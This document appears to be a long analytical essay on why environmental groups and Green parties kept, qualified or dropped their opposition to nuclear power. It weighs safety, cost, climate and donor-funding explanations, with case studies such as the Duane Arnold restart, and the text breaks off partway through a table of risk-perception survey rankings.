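In May 1979, five weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the directors called for a phased closure of the reactors already running. They wrote that the possibility of human failure "dooms the nuclear fuel cycle to unacceptable risks". Their alarm was understandable, since nobody yet had follow-up studies of the people living nearby. But human failure is always possible, so anyone who accepts that statement can never regard the safety condition of 1974 as met. The 1974 condition and the 1979 statement are both still on the Club's policy page.

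After Fukushima the Sierra Club resolved the tension in public. It published a web page that described the organisation as "unequivocally opposed to nuclear energy" and claimed that none of the technology's fundamental problems had ever been addressed. This was close to true of waste, since the United States still had no repository, but it was wrong about reactor safety. Regulators and operators had made many changes after Three Mile Island, and although one can argue that those changes fell short, they did address the problem.

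The Club's local leaders pressed for a harder policy. In September 2023 its Council of Club Leaders, which represents the chapters, voted 30 to 8, with 6 abstentions, to ask the board to build opposition to nuclear power into its climate work and to replace existing reactors urgently. Sierra Club's *Club Documents* links the resolution to the Iowa chapter. The local leaders called nuclear power a false climate solution that was "too costly, dirty, and dangerous". The board readopted the 1974 policy on 18 May 2024. In a resolution recommending this, the Sierra Club (2024) conservation committee said that the problems of safety, waste and weapons "have not been addressed" and that subsidies for reactors diverted money from wind and solar. The committee cited no studies and did not ask what evidence would satisfy the conditions it wanted the board to keep.

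This episode counts against a purely financial explanation of the Club's opposition, because chapter leaders, who are mostly volunteers, were pressing the paid staff to campaign harder.

Sierra Club's *nuclear subsidies and bailouts* (2025) sets out a protocol for compromise. By default, the Club opposes subsidizing existing nuclear plants or extending their lives, but it can make rare exceptions after its anti-coal and anti-nuclear teams have both given their recommendations. When it does, staff must stress that the Club still opposes nuclear power and did everything it could to avoid the deal. A chapter negotiating a coal closure could therefore let a reactor keep running without the Club changing its position on nuclear power.

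### Other environmental groups

Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace also still oppose nuclear power, and both now rely heavily on climate arguments. Many environmental groups take part in United Nations climate talks through a large alliance called Climate Action Network. According to *Why are climate activists so against nuclear?* by dalewen, a critic who worked with such networks for more than a decade, the alliance wants countries to phase out nuclear power and exclude it from climate finance.

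In 2018, by contrast, the Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *The Nuclear Power Dilemma* that more than a third of American plants were unprofitable or due to close, and that gas would replace much of their output. It favoured a price on carbon, and it accepted temporary financial help for struggling plants if they met high safety standards and their owners could show they needed it. Ken Kimmell, then its president, wrote that the group kept an open mind even about tools that were "not our personal favorites".

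The Breakthrough Institute's *These Organizations Oppose Nuclear for Unclear Reasons* treats this as little more than a sign of internal strain and calls the Union's policy an "undeclared war". The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, is right that the Union's comments at NRC hearings are nearly always critical. But so would be the comments of a watchdog that wants reactors to run safely. The 2018 report is better evidence of the Union's position, because in it the group accepted public spending on reactors, which a committed opponent would have rejected.

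Audubon, the bird conservation society, went quiet about nuclear power. It worked to close the Indian Point reactors near New York City about thirty years ago and opposed nuclear power for years afterwards, partly because radiation from Chernobyl and Fukushima harmed birds. It now notes without comment that clean energy bills in Congress contain help for reactors, according to the Breakthrough Institute, and one of its senior executives appeared at an industry convention in 2021. Silence lets an organisation stop campaigning without telling its older members that it was mistaken. Audubon hasn't explained what changed, so outsiders can't learn much from its silence.

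The Nature Conservancy supports nuclear power outright, mainly because of climate change and land use. It wants nuclear to provide 33% of the world's energy by 2050, against about 8% if current trends continue. The Conservancy estimates that Georgia would need 75,000 acres to get 20% of its electricity from solar power instead of 2%. That is about 0.2% of the state, so the argument about land matters more for particular habitats than for the total area.

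Amory Lovins, a physicist who has criticised nuclear power since the 1970s, rejects the land argument. In a comment printed in nuclear-news' *UK’s Green Party goes nuclear* (2026), he argues that ground-mounted solar and nuclear power need similar areas if mines and other fuel facilities are included, and that wind needs far less. For wind, he counts only the ground under the turbines and roads, since farmers can use the rest. This is fair for farmland, but less so for forests that builders have to cut roads through.

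Some groups have a much narrower objection. AARP, which represents older Americans, is concerned with who pays. It fought a 2019 Ohio law that charged electricity customers to keep two reactors open, and placed advertisements in Iowa against letting a utility bill customers for studying small reactors. AARP's record is a useful standard for judging other groups because it shows how an organisation behaves when cost really is its main reason. AARP opposes the charge on the bill and says little about radiation or waste.

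### Peace groups and the link to weapons

A safe reactor can still help a country build a bomb. The plants that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons, and spent fuel contains plutonium that a chemical plant can separate. A civilian programme also trains the necessary specialists and gives a government an innocent reason to buy the equipment. Groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament can therefore still oppose nuclear power for their original reason, its link to weapons, without ignoring any of the health evidence.

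Their argument applies better to some countries than others. In the blog post *Disastrous motion at Green Party Conference*, the energy researcher Toke objects that Britain sets a bad example by building reactors while nuclear weapons are at the centre of conflict in the Middle East, and he names Israel, Iran and Saudi Arabia. But Israel has no nuclear power stations, and Britain has had nuclear weapons since 1952, so closing a British reactor would not directly keep the bomb from anyone. Britain's example may still influence other governments, though that effect would be very hard to measure.

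Peace groups don't always keep to the weapons argument either. In August 2021 Physicians for Social Responsibility and more than 100 other groups and individuals, including the League of Women Voters, signed a letter to congressional leaders. They opposed subsidies for ageing plants and called nuclear power too dirty, dangerous, expensive and slow to solve the climate crisis.

### The Green parties

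Green parties grew out of the same movement, although political parties aren't mission-driven groups, since they depend on votes as well as on donations and fees. Green party members can overturn a policy at a conference, which few members of a large charity can do.

The Finnish Greens reversed their position most completely. They had left governing coalitions in 2002 and 2014 over plans for new reactors. In May 2022 their party congress voted by a large majority to treat nuclear power as sustainable energy, to support longer lives for existing plants and to make it easier to license small modular reactors, which companies hope to build largely in factories.

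The Greens of England and Wales followed in October 2026, much more cautiously. Jarvis (2026) reported the conference vote on 4 October in *Green Party abandons opposition to nuclear power*. The old policy was that "nuclear power, coal and incineration of waste will be phased out". Members replaced this with a commitment to phase out fossil fuels and other generators that conflict with the party's low-carbon and environmental goals. They also added nuclear fission to a list of low-carbon sources and deleted a promised ban on shipping nuclear fuel (World Nuclear News, *Green Party drops nuclear phase-out policy*, 2026). Wind and rooftop solar remain the party's main choices, and the new policy won't necessarily appear in its next election manifesto.

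Carla Denyer, the party's energy spokesperson, said that the change did not commit it to backing new reactors. She said that as energy secretary she would keep existing plants open and consider new ones "very carefully", weighing cost, speed and environmental effects. This is broadly consistent with her calling nuclear power "incredibly slow and incredibly expensive" in 2023, because cost and delay count mainly against new reactors. So does carbon, much of which comes from construction.

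*Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power* (2026), a Guardian report reprinted by nuclear-news, traces the old policy to the party's founding opposition to nuclear weapons. Supporters of the motion cited climate change. Eugene McCarthy, a co-founder of Greens for Nuclear, said the crisis was now too urgent for the party to rule out options because of accidents like Chernobyl in the 1980s. He didn't dispute that renewables were cheaper and quicker to build, but thought nuclear power could help keep supply steady. Andrew Stirling, an academic who has advised the government on energy, called the motion "completely irrational" because renewables with storage would cut emissions faster for the same money.

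Thirty-nine campaigners and academics then signed an open letter against the change, according to nuclear-news' *Climate scientists and campaigners round on English Greens over nuclear U-turn* (2026), a reprint from The National, a Scottish newspaper. The signatories included Mike Childs, head of science at Friends of the Earth, Doug Parr, chief scientist at Greenpeace UK, and Jonathon Porritt, a former co-chair of the party. They called nuclear power too slow, too hazardous and too costly. They stressed the hazards of military attack, cyberattacks using AI, and a changing climate, and pointed to Ukraine and the Gulf. In 2006, Greenpeace's best-known safety claims had been about cancer deaths from Chernobyl. The new emphasis is easier to defend, given the fighting around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since 2022.

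The policy may also change less in practice than its critics fear. Debra Cooper, who chairs the Greens in Bridgend, planned to ask the Wales Green Party in November to keep opposing nuclear projects. She argued that the new criteria, if the party applied them properly, would still rule out reactors in Wales (Shipton 2026, *‘Keep Wales nuclear free’ pleads activist*).

### One reactor, three groups

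In 2026, three American groups came to different conclusions about the same reactor. They are easier to compare than groups that were responding to different plants in different decades.

The Duane Arnold plant, near Palo, Iowa, has one 615-megawatt reactor. Its main owner, NextEra, had already decided to close it when a windstorm wrecked the cooling towers in August 2020, a couple of months before the planned closure. NextEra now wants to restart it by early 2029. Google has agreed to buy power from it for 25 years and would take more than 90% of the output for its data centres, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026). NextEra says the restart won't affect what other customers pay.

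The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) filed comments with the NRC on 2 March 2026 in support of transferring the plant's licence fully to NextEra. Its president, Manish Bapna, told Axios that NRDC had never before acted in support of an individual nuclear plant (*AI power demand cracks resistance to nuclear power*). NRDC's "preliminary view" was that the restart would probably benefit the climate and consumers. But in *Rising Demand, Real Choices*, it declined to take a final position until the regulatory process ends, and described its long-held concerns about safety, waste and cost as "unchanged". *Environmental group backs ownership plan at former Palo nuke plant* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Kit Kennedy, an NRDC managing director, also said the comments were not support for the restart overall.

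NRDC moved this far because data centres were pushing up demand for electricity and coal generation in Iowa had risen by 32% between 2024 and 2025, not because of any new study of radiation or accidents. Kennedy also called the plant safer than the alternatives, but the evidence that coal kills far more people than nuclear power was nearly twenty years old by then. The newer development was that coal or gas had become more likely to supply the electricity if the reactor didn't.

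The Sierra Club's Iowa chapter opposed the restart in *Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant Tries to Restart*. It objected to the waste, doubted that the NRC had legal authority to revive a closed reactor, warned of a cost to taxpayers and proposed solar, wind and batteries instead. It also argued that the plant had closed because it couldn't compete with renewables and that "nothing has changed". That last claim was mistaken, because a rich customer had signed up for 25 years, which greatly changed the economics of a plant that had closed for lack of money.

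Beyond Nuclear objected more specifically to Duane Arnold's containment, General Electric's Mark I, which is the same type as in the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima. The Mark I is small for the amount of steam and hydrogen that a severe accident can produce, and in 1972 a senior safety official at the Atomic Energy Commission recommended discouraging such designs. Beyond Nuclear's *NRDC lends its support to restart closed reactor* calls for the permanent closure of every Mark I reactor. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered the owners of these plants to install stronger vents to relieve the pressure. Beyond Nuclear doesn't think the vents fix the flaw, while NRDC made the post-Fukushima safety measures a requirement for the restart.

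Beyond Nuclear called NRDC's step a "disappointing reversal", which overstates it. Conditional acceptance is the right label at most, and only for this plant.

The groups disagreed most sharply about what would happen without the reactor, which health studies on nuclear power can't settle. At 90% of its capacity, Duane Arnold would produce about 4.8 terawatt-hours a year. At Our World in Data's rates, generating the same electricity would cause about 120 deaths a year with coal, about 15 with gas, and almost the same number as the reactor with wind or solar power. NRDC expected coal and gas to fill much of the gap. The Sierra Club chapter pointed out that NextEra had abandoned four solar projects in favour of the restart. Google might also build fewer data centres in Iowa without the reactor. In that case, much of the reactor's output would serve new demand and wouldn't displace any other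 source, which doesn't suit either group's argument very well.

Google's contract removes much of the objection about cost to consumers, but in September 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a loan of up to $1.9 billion for the restart (Billingham, 2026, *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9B to help restart Duane Arnold*). Taxpayers lose nothing if NextEra repays it, but they now carry some of the risk. NRDC had based its comments on the principle that data centres should run on "privately funded" clean power. Its response to the loan will be a small test of how seriously it takes its own conditions.

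It has time to decide, because the main bundle of approvals for restarting Duane Arnold may not come until January 2028. The NRC approved the plant's licence transfer on 30 March 2026 (NRC, *Duane Arnold Energy Center and the Associated Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation*, 2026) and later issued a draft finding that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (American Nuclear Society, *NRC issues draft EA/FONSI for Duane Arnold restart*). Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club lost a separate case over how the NRC reviews accident risks when it renews licences (Patel, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*, 2026).

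### Where the groups ended up

The table leaves out the Nature Conservancy, which was never a leading opponent, and AARP, which objects to particular charges rather than to nuclear power.

| Group | Latest position | Main reasons | Lifting condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | Opposes new reactors and wants existing ones closed (2024) | Safety, waste and weapons, with cost and climate added | Safety problems resolved and regulation adequate, with no test for either | Same position, new reasons |
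| Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace UK | Senior staff oppose the English Greens' change (2026) | Speed, cost, military attack | None in the letter | Same position, new reasons |
| Beyond Nuclear | Wants all Mark I reactors closed (2026) | Weak containment, accident risk | None | Same position and reasons |
| Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament | Opposes nuclear power | Link to weapons | None | Same position and reasons |
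| Union of Concerned Scientists | Accepts aid for some existing plants (2018) | Gas would replace them | High safety standards and proof of need | Conditional acceptance |
| NRDC | Supports one licence transfer (2026) | Rising demand, coal | Safety shown in the NRC's review | Conditional acceptance, for one plant |
| Greens of England and Wales | Judge projects case by case (2026) | Climate | Cost, speed and environmental effects | Conditional acceptance |
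| Finnish Greens | Support nuclear power (2022) | Climate | Not applicable | Reversal |
| Audubon | None stated | None stated | None | Opposition lapsed |

Among the groups that changed position and gave reasons, the main reason was climate change. They came to worry more about what would replace reactors, but don't seem to have concluded that reactors were safer than they had thought. This may be sensible, since a power station has to be compared with the alternatives. It also means that better evidence on safety, by itself, changed few official positions.

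### Does a change of reasons show bad faith?

Supporters of nuclear power often accuse the groups of changing their reasons while keeping the same conclusion. They say that campaigners argued in the 1970s that reactors would kill people, then switched to arguing that reactors were too expensive and too slow when the first claim became hard to defend. On this view, safety was probably never the real reason for their opposition.

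The first problem with this charge is that the cost argument is old. The Sierra Club objected to the industry's cheap insurance in 1972. Lovins, who then worked for Friends of the Earth, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that large power stations were a poor investment compared with efficiency and small renewable sources. He made much the same case in his 2026 comment on the English Greens, writing that nuclear power has no climate case without a business case. Rob Okun, one of 1,414 people arrested at the Seabrook building site in New Hampshire in 1977, recalls in *New England Governors* (2026) that protesters already thought nuclear power "absurdly expensive". His memory is weaker evidence than the documents from 1972 and 1976, but it is consistent with them.

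The cost argument was also often right. Flamanville 3 in France took seventeen years to build instead of five, and the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost more than twice their original budget. Even the Breakthrough Institute concedes that Vogtle discouraged utilities from building reactors. It is hard to accuse the groups of bad faith for predictions that came true, unless their own lawsuits and lobbying caused the overruns, which is a separate question.

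The argument that nuclear power is too slow really is newer, because it only makes sense if there is a deadline. Few campaigners in 1974 thought the world had to stop burning coal by a certain date. The argument is legitimate, but it becomes less convincing the longer a group uses it. A reactor dismissed as too slow in 2008 could have been running by 2025, even if it had taken as long to build as Flamanville. The argument hardly applies to Duane Arnold, which could be running again within three years.

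The Sierra Club has added new reasons without giving up its old ones, so "moving the goalposts" is a poor description of it too. It still cites safety, waste and weapons, and has added cost and climate. A group can honestly hold several reasons, and answering one of them need not change its position. But the more independent reasons a group holds, the less any single piece of evidence can change its mind, so it is important to check each reason separately and drop the ones that fail. The Club has rarely done this in public. The only condition from its 1974 resolution that it no longer cites is the one about economic growth, and that condition had clearly not been met.

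A better test of sincerity is whether a group that complains of cost and delay objects less to existing plants than to new ones. Denyer, NRDC and the Union of Concerned Scientists pass this test. The Sierra Club's local leaders called nuclear power too costly in 2023 and, in the same resolution, asked for the urgent replacement of reactors whose construction costs had been incurred decades earlier. An old plant can still lose money, as several did when gas was cheap, but that is a reason to refuse a subsidy and let the owner decide whether to keep it running. The Iowa chapter kept its objection to Duane Arnold after Google had agreed to pay. It had other reasons, waste above all, and may hold them sincerely, but cost evidently did not decide its position.

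## What financial records and insider accounts show about fundraising

The financial explanation for why groups keep opposing nuclear power assumes that donors who hate it would stop giving to a group that accepted it. This assumption is plausible but hard to test, because groups publish their total income but rarely report how much each campaign raised.

### How donations could hold a position in place

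In *Political Parties* (1911), the German sociologist Robert Michels described how Germany's Social Democrats had changed. The party had set out to overthrow capitalism, and over time it acquired newspapers, funds and a large paid staff. Its officials depended on the party for their income and grew wary of anything that might provoke the government into banning it. Sociologists treat this as the classic case of goal displacement.

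James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, gave a milder account in *Political Organizations* (1973). He argued that leaders needn't be selfish, but they have to keep members and money coming in before they can do anything else. He called this task organisational maintenance. Some organisations can offer members something useful in return, such as insurance, but a campaign group mostly offers the satisfaction of serving a cause, so its director risks losing support whenever she compromises on it.

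Neither writer's theory by itself predicts that a group will refuse to change its position. The party officials Michels described protected their party by becoming more moderate. If a group takes the positions that bring in money, goal displacement can explain lasting opposition to nuclear power only if donors were paying for that opposition.

An organisation can also survive by adopting a new goal once it has reached its old one, which the sociologist David Sills described in *The Volunteers* (1957), his study of the March of Dimes. This is known as goal succession. The March of Dimes raised money in the United States to fight polio, a goal that the Salk vaccine largely achieved in 1955. In 1958 it took up birth defects, and it still exists. Climate change gave the broad environmental groups an equally good cause to replace nuclear power. But a group that accepts nuclear power after opposing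 it for fifty years has to tell some of its donors that they were wrong, whereas the March of Dimes could tell its donors that they had succeeded.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could keep a group from changing its position. Suppose 100,000 donors each give $50 a year, for an income of $5 million. Half would welcome a change of position on nuclear power, 30% wouldn't mind, and 20% would leave. After the change, 20,000 donors leave and 3,000 join, so the group has 83,000 donors and an income of $4.15 million. Income has fallen by 17% even though four-fifths of the original donors accepted the new position. The half who welcomed it don't make up the loss because they were already giving.

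The result depends almost entirely on how many people would leave. If only 2% did, the same 3,000 recruits would more than replace them, and income would rise by $50,000. A foundation that liked the new position could also offset the loss in the first case with a grant of $850,000 a year. A director who has never tried the change can't be sure how many people would leave, and she probably hears most from those who would.

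### NRDC's lunch and its closed programme

NRDC is the best-documented case. The most quoted evidence about it is a 2014 lunch conversation between Frances Beinecke, then NRDC's president, and Steve Kirsch, a Californian entrepreneur and philanthropist. According to Axios' *The left's nuclear problem* (November 2017), Beinecke told Kirsch that NRDC couldn't back nuclear power partly because it would lose donations. Axios attributed this to Kirsch and his colleague James Hansen, a climate scientist at Columbia University.

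The fundraising explanation predicts this kind of worry, but the account is weak evidence. It is second-hand, it appeared three years after the lunch, and both men are advocates of nuclear power. Axios quoted Kirsch only as confirming that the lunch took place and that "there was no movement". NRDC declined to comment, and Beinecke, who retired later in 2014, didn't respond, so nobody has denied the account either. Even if she said it, she was giving one reason among several. Blaming donors is also a tactful way to answer a wealthy man who wants you to change your mind, because it avoids an argument about whether he is right.

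NRDC had given different reasons in public a few months earlier. In November 2013 Hansen and three other climate scientists published an open letter asking opponents of nuclear power to reconsider. Five leaders of NRDC's energy programme, including Bryk, Carter and Ralph Cavanagh, replied in *Response to an Open Letter on the Future of Nuclear Power*. They agreed about the danger of climate change but disputed the scientists' case for nuclear power. According to The Brad Blog, Cavanagh told CNN that NRDC hadn't rejected nuclear power out of hand, but that nuclear power's safety problems and costs were too high. These statements show that NRDC had other reasons to give, but they don't disprove Kirsch's account, because a group that was following its donors would be unlikely to say so.

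Better evidence from 2023 shows that donors had moved from nuclear issues to climate change, which the groups' critics might not expect. Non-profits around the world spent $8 billion on climate change in 2021. The New York Times (2023) reported that NRDC had closed its nuclear programme and laid off its top nuclear lawyer, Geoffrey Fettus. He had led decades of lawsuits to make the Energy Department clean up radioactive waste and to stop the Yucca Mountain repository. Marylia Kelley, the former head of a group that monitors the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, said that funders with nuclear or toxics programmes had "left those fields entirely".

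If fighting the nuclear industry had reliably raised money, NRDC would have had good reason to continue. The closure suggests that by 2023 the work was a burden on its budget. It is weaker evidence about NRDC's position on nuclear power, since a group can stop suing over radioactive waste and still dislike reactors. Much of the waste in Fettus's cases also came from making weapons.

Donors may have begun to push some groups towards supporting nuclear power. Beyond Nuclear's *NRDC funding squeeze eliminates its mission as a public watchdog* quotes another Times passage saying that environmental groups' growing support for nuclear power "often comes with hefty donations" from people worried about the climate. Less than three years after closing its programme, NRDC supported the licence transfer at Duane Arnold. That timing would fit NRDC following its donors, but rising coal use in Iowa explains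 the decision at least as well, and NRDC's staff had the same reasons as its donors to worry more about climate change.

### Did competitors pay for the opposition?

A darker version of the argument is that fossil fuel companies paid environmental groups to attack nuclear power, a competing energy source. Such a gift could explain a group's position only if it came before the group took that position, or at least kept the group from changing it later.

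The oldest claim is that Robert O. Anderson, head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (ARCO), gave David Brower money to help start Friends of the Earth. Adams (2013), in *Robert O. Anderson*, puts the gift at $200,000, a figure from a book on oil politics by F. William Engdahl. Wikipedia's *Friends of the Earth* gives $500,000 in 2019 dollars, or about $70,000 in 1969 dollars. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly three, but Anderson's support isn't in serious doubt. Amory Lovins, who worked for Friends of the Earth in the 1970s, accepts that Anderson was a donor.

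Brower already opposed nuclear power when Anderson gave him the money. Even Atomic Insights, the blog where Rod Adams has pressed the claim, says Brower turned against reactors before he left the Sierra Club. In an exchange reproduced in Atomic Insights' *Smoking gun*, Lovins calls the idea that Anderson was buying an attack on a competitor "a bizarre conspiracy theory". He points out that Friends of the Earth fought hard against ARCO's own pipeline across Alaska.

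Adams answers that oil companies gain when campaigners block new supplies, because oil from existing wells becomes more expensive. That could be true of some companies, but ARCO had found the huge Prudhoe Bay field in 1968 and needed the pipeline to sell the oil. Adams is right that oil competed with reactors, because many power stations then burned it. He also has a financial interest, as managing partner of a fund that invests in new reactor designs.

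Chesapeake Energy's gifts to the Sierra Club were much larger. In 2012, TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed that the Club had accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010, mostly from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The Club kept the gifts anonymous and spent them on Beyond Coal, its campaign against coal plants. In 2009, the Club's director, Carl Pope, joined McClendon on trips to promote gas over coal. Gas has often replaced the output of closed reactors, so Chesapeake also stood to gain from the Club's opposition to nuclear power.

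But the Club had wanted reactors closed since 1979, so Chesapeake can't have bought that position. The gifts might have discouraged the Club from reconsidering it, though there is no sign that the Club was about to do so. It is more reasonable to worry that the gifts affected the Club's view of gas. Michael Brune, who became director in 2010, said that the money came with no conditions. He also told the board that the size and secrecy of the gifts had kept the Club from being open with its supporters.

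In Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, Brune puts the total at more than $26 million and says he persuaded the board to stop taking money from fossil fuel companies in August 2010, when local chapters were complaining about drilling near members' homes. He told TIME that this meant refusing another $30 million, "a quarter of our budget for an entire year", and the Club had to cut staff. Chesapeake says that both sides agreed to end the funding. By Brune's account, the leaders put their members' objections ahead of a very large donor, which is hard to explain if money alone decided what the Club did. However, members also give the Club money, and in 2011 Michael Bloomberg gave the same campaign $50 million.

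Michael Shellenberger, who founded the pro-nuclear group Environmental Progress, gives larger totals in *Corporate & Energy Interest Funding for Anti-Nuclear Groups*. He lists $136 million that the Sierra Club took from gas and renewable energy interests, and at least $60 million that the Environmental Defense Fund received from oil, gas and renewables investors. These figures are hard to interpret because they combine gas with renewables. The Sierra Club has long campaigned for solar power, so solar investors may support it because they already agree with it. His figure for NRDC, at least $70 million, is money that NRDC had itself invested in energy businesses, not donations it received. He gives no amounts for Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, and complains only that they won't disclose their donors. That criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence of who the donors are.

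Some politicians have also accused NRDC of taking Russian gas money through Sea Change, an environmental foundation. NRDC denies it and says all of Sea Change's money comes from one American family, the Simonses. It blames the story on a front group run by Berman and Company, a communications firm, and says Politico, the Washington Post and Inside Philanthropy examined and rejected the claim. NRDC is an interested party, but it names the source of the money, and the claim deserves no weight until the accusers produce a record of a Russian payment.

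### The three-billion-dollar figure

The largest figures in this debate come from Capital Research Center, a conservative organisation that investigates non-profits. In July 2025, it examined more than 300 groups in *The opposition to emissions-free nuclear power* and put their combined annual revenue above $3.3 billion. The Center's *Anti-nuclear advocates raking in $9.3 million per day* later raised the total to more than $3.4 billion.

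These totals count everything the groups earn, whatever they spend it on. Many organisations are counted as opponents because they signed a joint letter. One letter from August 2022, with 650 signatories, was mainly about permits for fossil fuel projects but also listed nuclear power among "false solutions". Church World Service (a relief agency), the California Teachers Association, Oxfam America and the civil rights group NAACP account for about $658 million of the later total, nearly a fifth. None of the 25 richest organisations on the list exists mainly to oppose nuclear power. The list also includes all of NRDC's $204 million, although NRDC had shut its nuclear programme.

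The total grows as the Center adds groups to its list. In August 2023 it was $2.3 billion, from fewer than 200 groups, according to the Center's website InfluenceWatch. If the groups spent 1% of their income opposing nuclear power, that would be about $34 million a year, but nobody knows the real share.

The Center counts donors in the same way. It names Bloomberg Philanthropies as a major supporter of anti-nuclear groups because the foundation gave at least $80 million to organisations on the list between 2020 and 2023. Yet the head of Bloomberg's environment programme told Axios in 2017 that he didn't oppose nuclear power, since, unlike coal, it wasn't killing people. He had just committed $116 million to closing coal plants.

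### Grants that were actually for nuclear work

Tax filings don't settle the matter because American charities needn't report spending by issue. They must report their income and describe their main programmes, but a broad group's work on reactors is usually included under a larger heading such as energy or climate.

Grant records are better, because foundations often say what a grant is for. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) covers 2,502 grants, totaling $556.7 million, that 19 American foundations made for climate and energy work between 2011 and 2015. It sorts each grant by its main purpose. The table shows a selection.

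| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting renewables and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25.2% |
| Opposing or limiting coal | $42.2 million | 7.6% |
| Opposing or limiting gas drilling | $6.8 million | 1.2% |
| Carbon capture and storage | $1.3 million | 0.2% |
| Opposing nuclear power | $0.175 million | 0.03% |
| Promoting nuclear power | none | 0% |

The Park Foundation gave all of the $175,000, which funded opposition to reactors on grounds of cost and safety. The foundations spent about 240 times as much on fighting coal. The Sierra Club received more than any other organisation, $48.9 million, but at least $35 million of that was for its work against coal.

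Nisbet's count has gaps because several foundations' records were incomplete and he had to leave out Sea Change, whose grants weren't public. A grant for general support could also have paid for anti-nuclear work without appearing in the table. His figure of zero for promoting nuclear power looks wrong too. The Hewlett Foundation's *Energy Innovation Reform Project* (2015) records a $200,000 grant, awarded in November 2015, for a "Nuclear Reform Project" to persuade policymakers to change rules that hold back research on smaller reactors. If that grant is included, the foundations spent slightly more in favour of nuclear power than against it, though they spent almost nothing on either.

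The foundations could still have influenced the groups indirectly. They offered $140 million for promoting renewables and efficiency, while a group that wanted to promote reactors had almost nowhere to apply for money. Johannes Ackva of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that funders neglect nuclear power out of conformity, because supporting it hurts their reputation in a way that supporting solar doesn't. He made the argument in 2026 alongside Giving Green, another adviser to climate donors, when both were defending their nuclear grants against a critic. He may be right, but money for promoting solar power gives groups less reason to attack reactors than money for attacking them would.

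### Money on the other side

Pro-nuclear groups have donors too. In 2019, Inside Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Critical Nuclear Moment* reported estimates that up to $5 million a year went to pro-nuclear think tanks and advocacy groups. Inside Philanthropy interviewed funders including Rachel Pritzker, who runs a family foundation, and Arnold Ventures. Ackva's estimate for 2026 is $10 million to $20 million. Giving Green says that nuclear power's share of its grants fell from 17.5% in 2023 to 1.7% in 2025, but the amount roughly tripled, from about $100,000 to about $310,000, because its fund grew.

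These sums are small compared with the big environmental groups' total income, but they pay for work specifically on nuclear power, so it is fairer to compare them with what those groups spend on opposing it. That figure is unknown, so pro-nuclear campaigners can't assume they are outspent.

The nuclear industry has given pro-nuclear groups less money than one might expect. Many utilities that own reactors also own gas plants and don't want campaigners to set one against the other. Mark Nelson, then at Environmental Progress, told Inside Philanthropy that most owners were content with "managed decline", and that some firms earn a great deal from dismantling closed plants. But the industry can spend heavily when its own plants are at stake. In 2023 a jury convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House, over about $60 million that the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates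 had secretly paid to help him win power and pass a 2019 law rescuing two reactors.

Nucleation Capital (2026), the nuclear investment fund that Adams manages, also tries to put pressure on environmental groups through their donors. It urges people to stop giving to the Sierra Club, NRDC, Friends of the Earth and other groups. If many donors stopped, the toy calculation would change, because the groups would also lose supporters by keeping their old position.

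### How much fundraising explains

The most direct test would compare the income of groups that changed position with that of similar groups that didn't, but nobody seems to have published one. Capital Research Center put NRDC's income at $193 million in its July 2025 list and $204 million in the later one. NRDC evidently didn't collapse after closing its nuclear programme, but both figures probably predate its 2026 filing, so they don't measure how softening its position affected its income.

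The Sierra Club kept its position on nuclear power and still lost income. *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump* (McDonnell, 2026) describes several years of layoffs, falling membership and revenue, and internal disputes over how far the Club should campaign on race, labour and other social issues. Its director, Loren Blackford, said that membership was rising again and that any stance gains the Club some supporters and loses it others. Nobody could separate the effect of its nuclear policy from the effects of its many other disputes.

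The fundraising explanation fits only some of the groups. Beyond Nuclear, which has no other cause, still opposes nuclear power, while NRDC and the Union of Concerned Scientists, on this explanation, could soften their opposition because they had other work. But the Sierra Club, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also have plenty of other work, and they haven't softened theirs. It would help to know whether donations jumped after Three Mile Island or Fukushima, and how members responded to appeals about reactors compared with appeals about forests or whales. The groups presumably have these figures but have little reason to publish them.

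The evidence that competitors bought the opposition is poor, because the known gifts went to people who already opposed nuclear power. Foundations gave almost nothing for anti-nuclear work in the years Nisbet studied. Money affected how much nuclear work NRDC could do, but the claim that fear of losing donors determined its position comes from one second-hand story.

The main untested possibility is that small donors keep environmental groups opposed to nuclear power. Mike Berkowitz, who advises Pritzker, told Inside Philanthropy that the large groups have historically responded more to small donors than to big foundations. If he is right, a director might well keep opposing nuclear power for fear of losing thousands of $50 gifts, and no grant database would show it. Even then, money would explain only the director's position, because the donors themselves gain no money by opposing nuclear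 power.

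## What surveys and experiments show about identity

Fear of losing income can't explain why donors and volunteers oppose nuclear power. Group loyalty might explain it, but so might a sincere fear of accidents.

### What people fear about reactors

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and other psychologists in Oregon asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 professional risk assessors. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic 1987) gives the rankings, with 1 as the riskiest.

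| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

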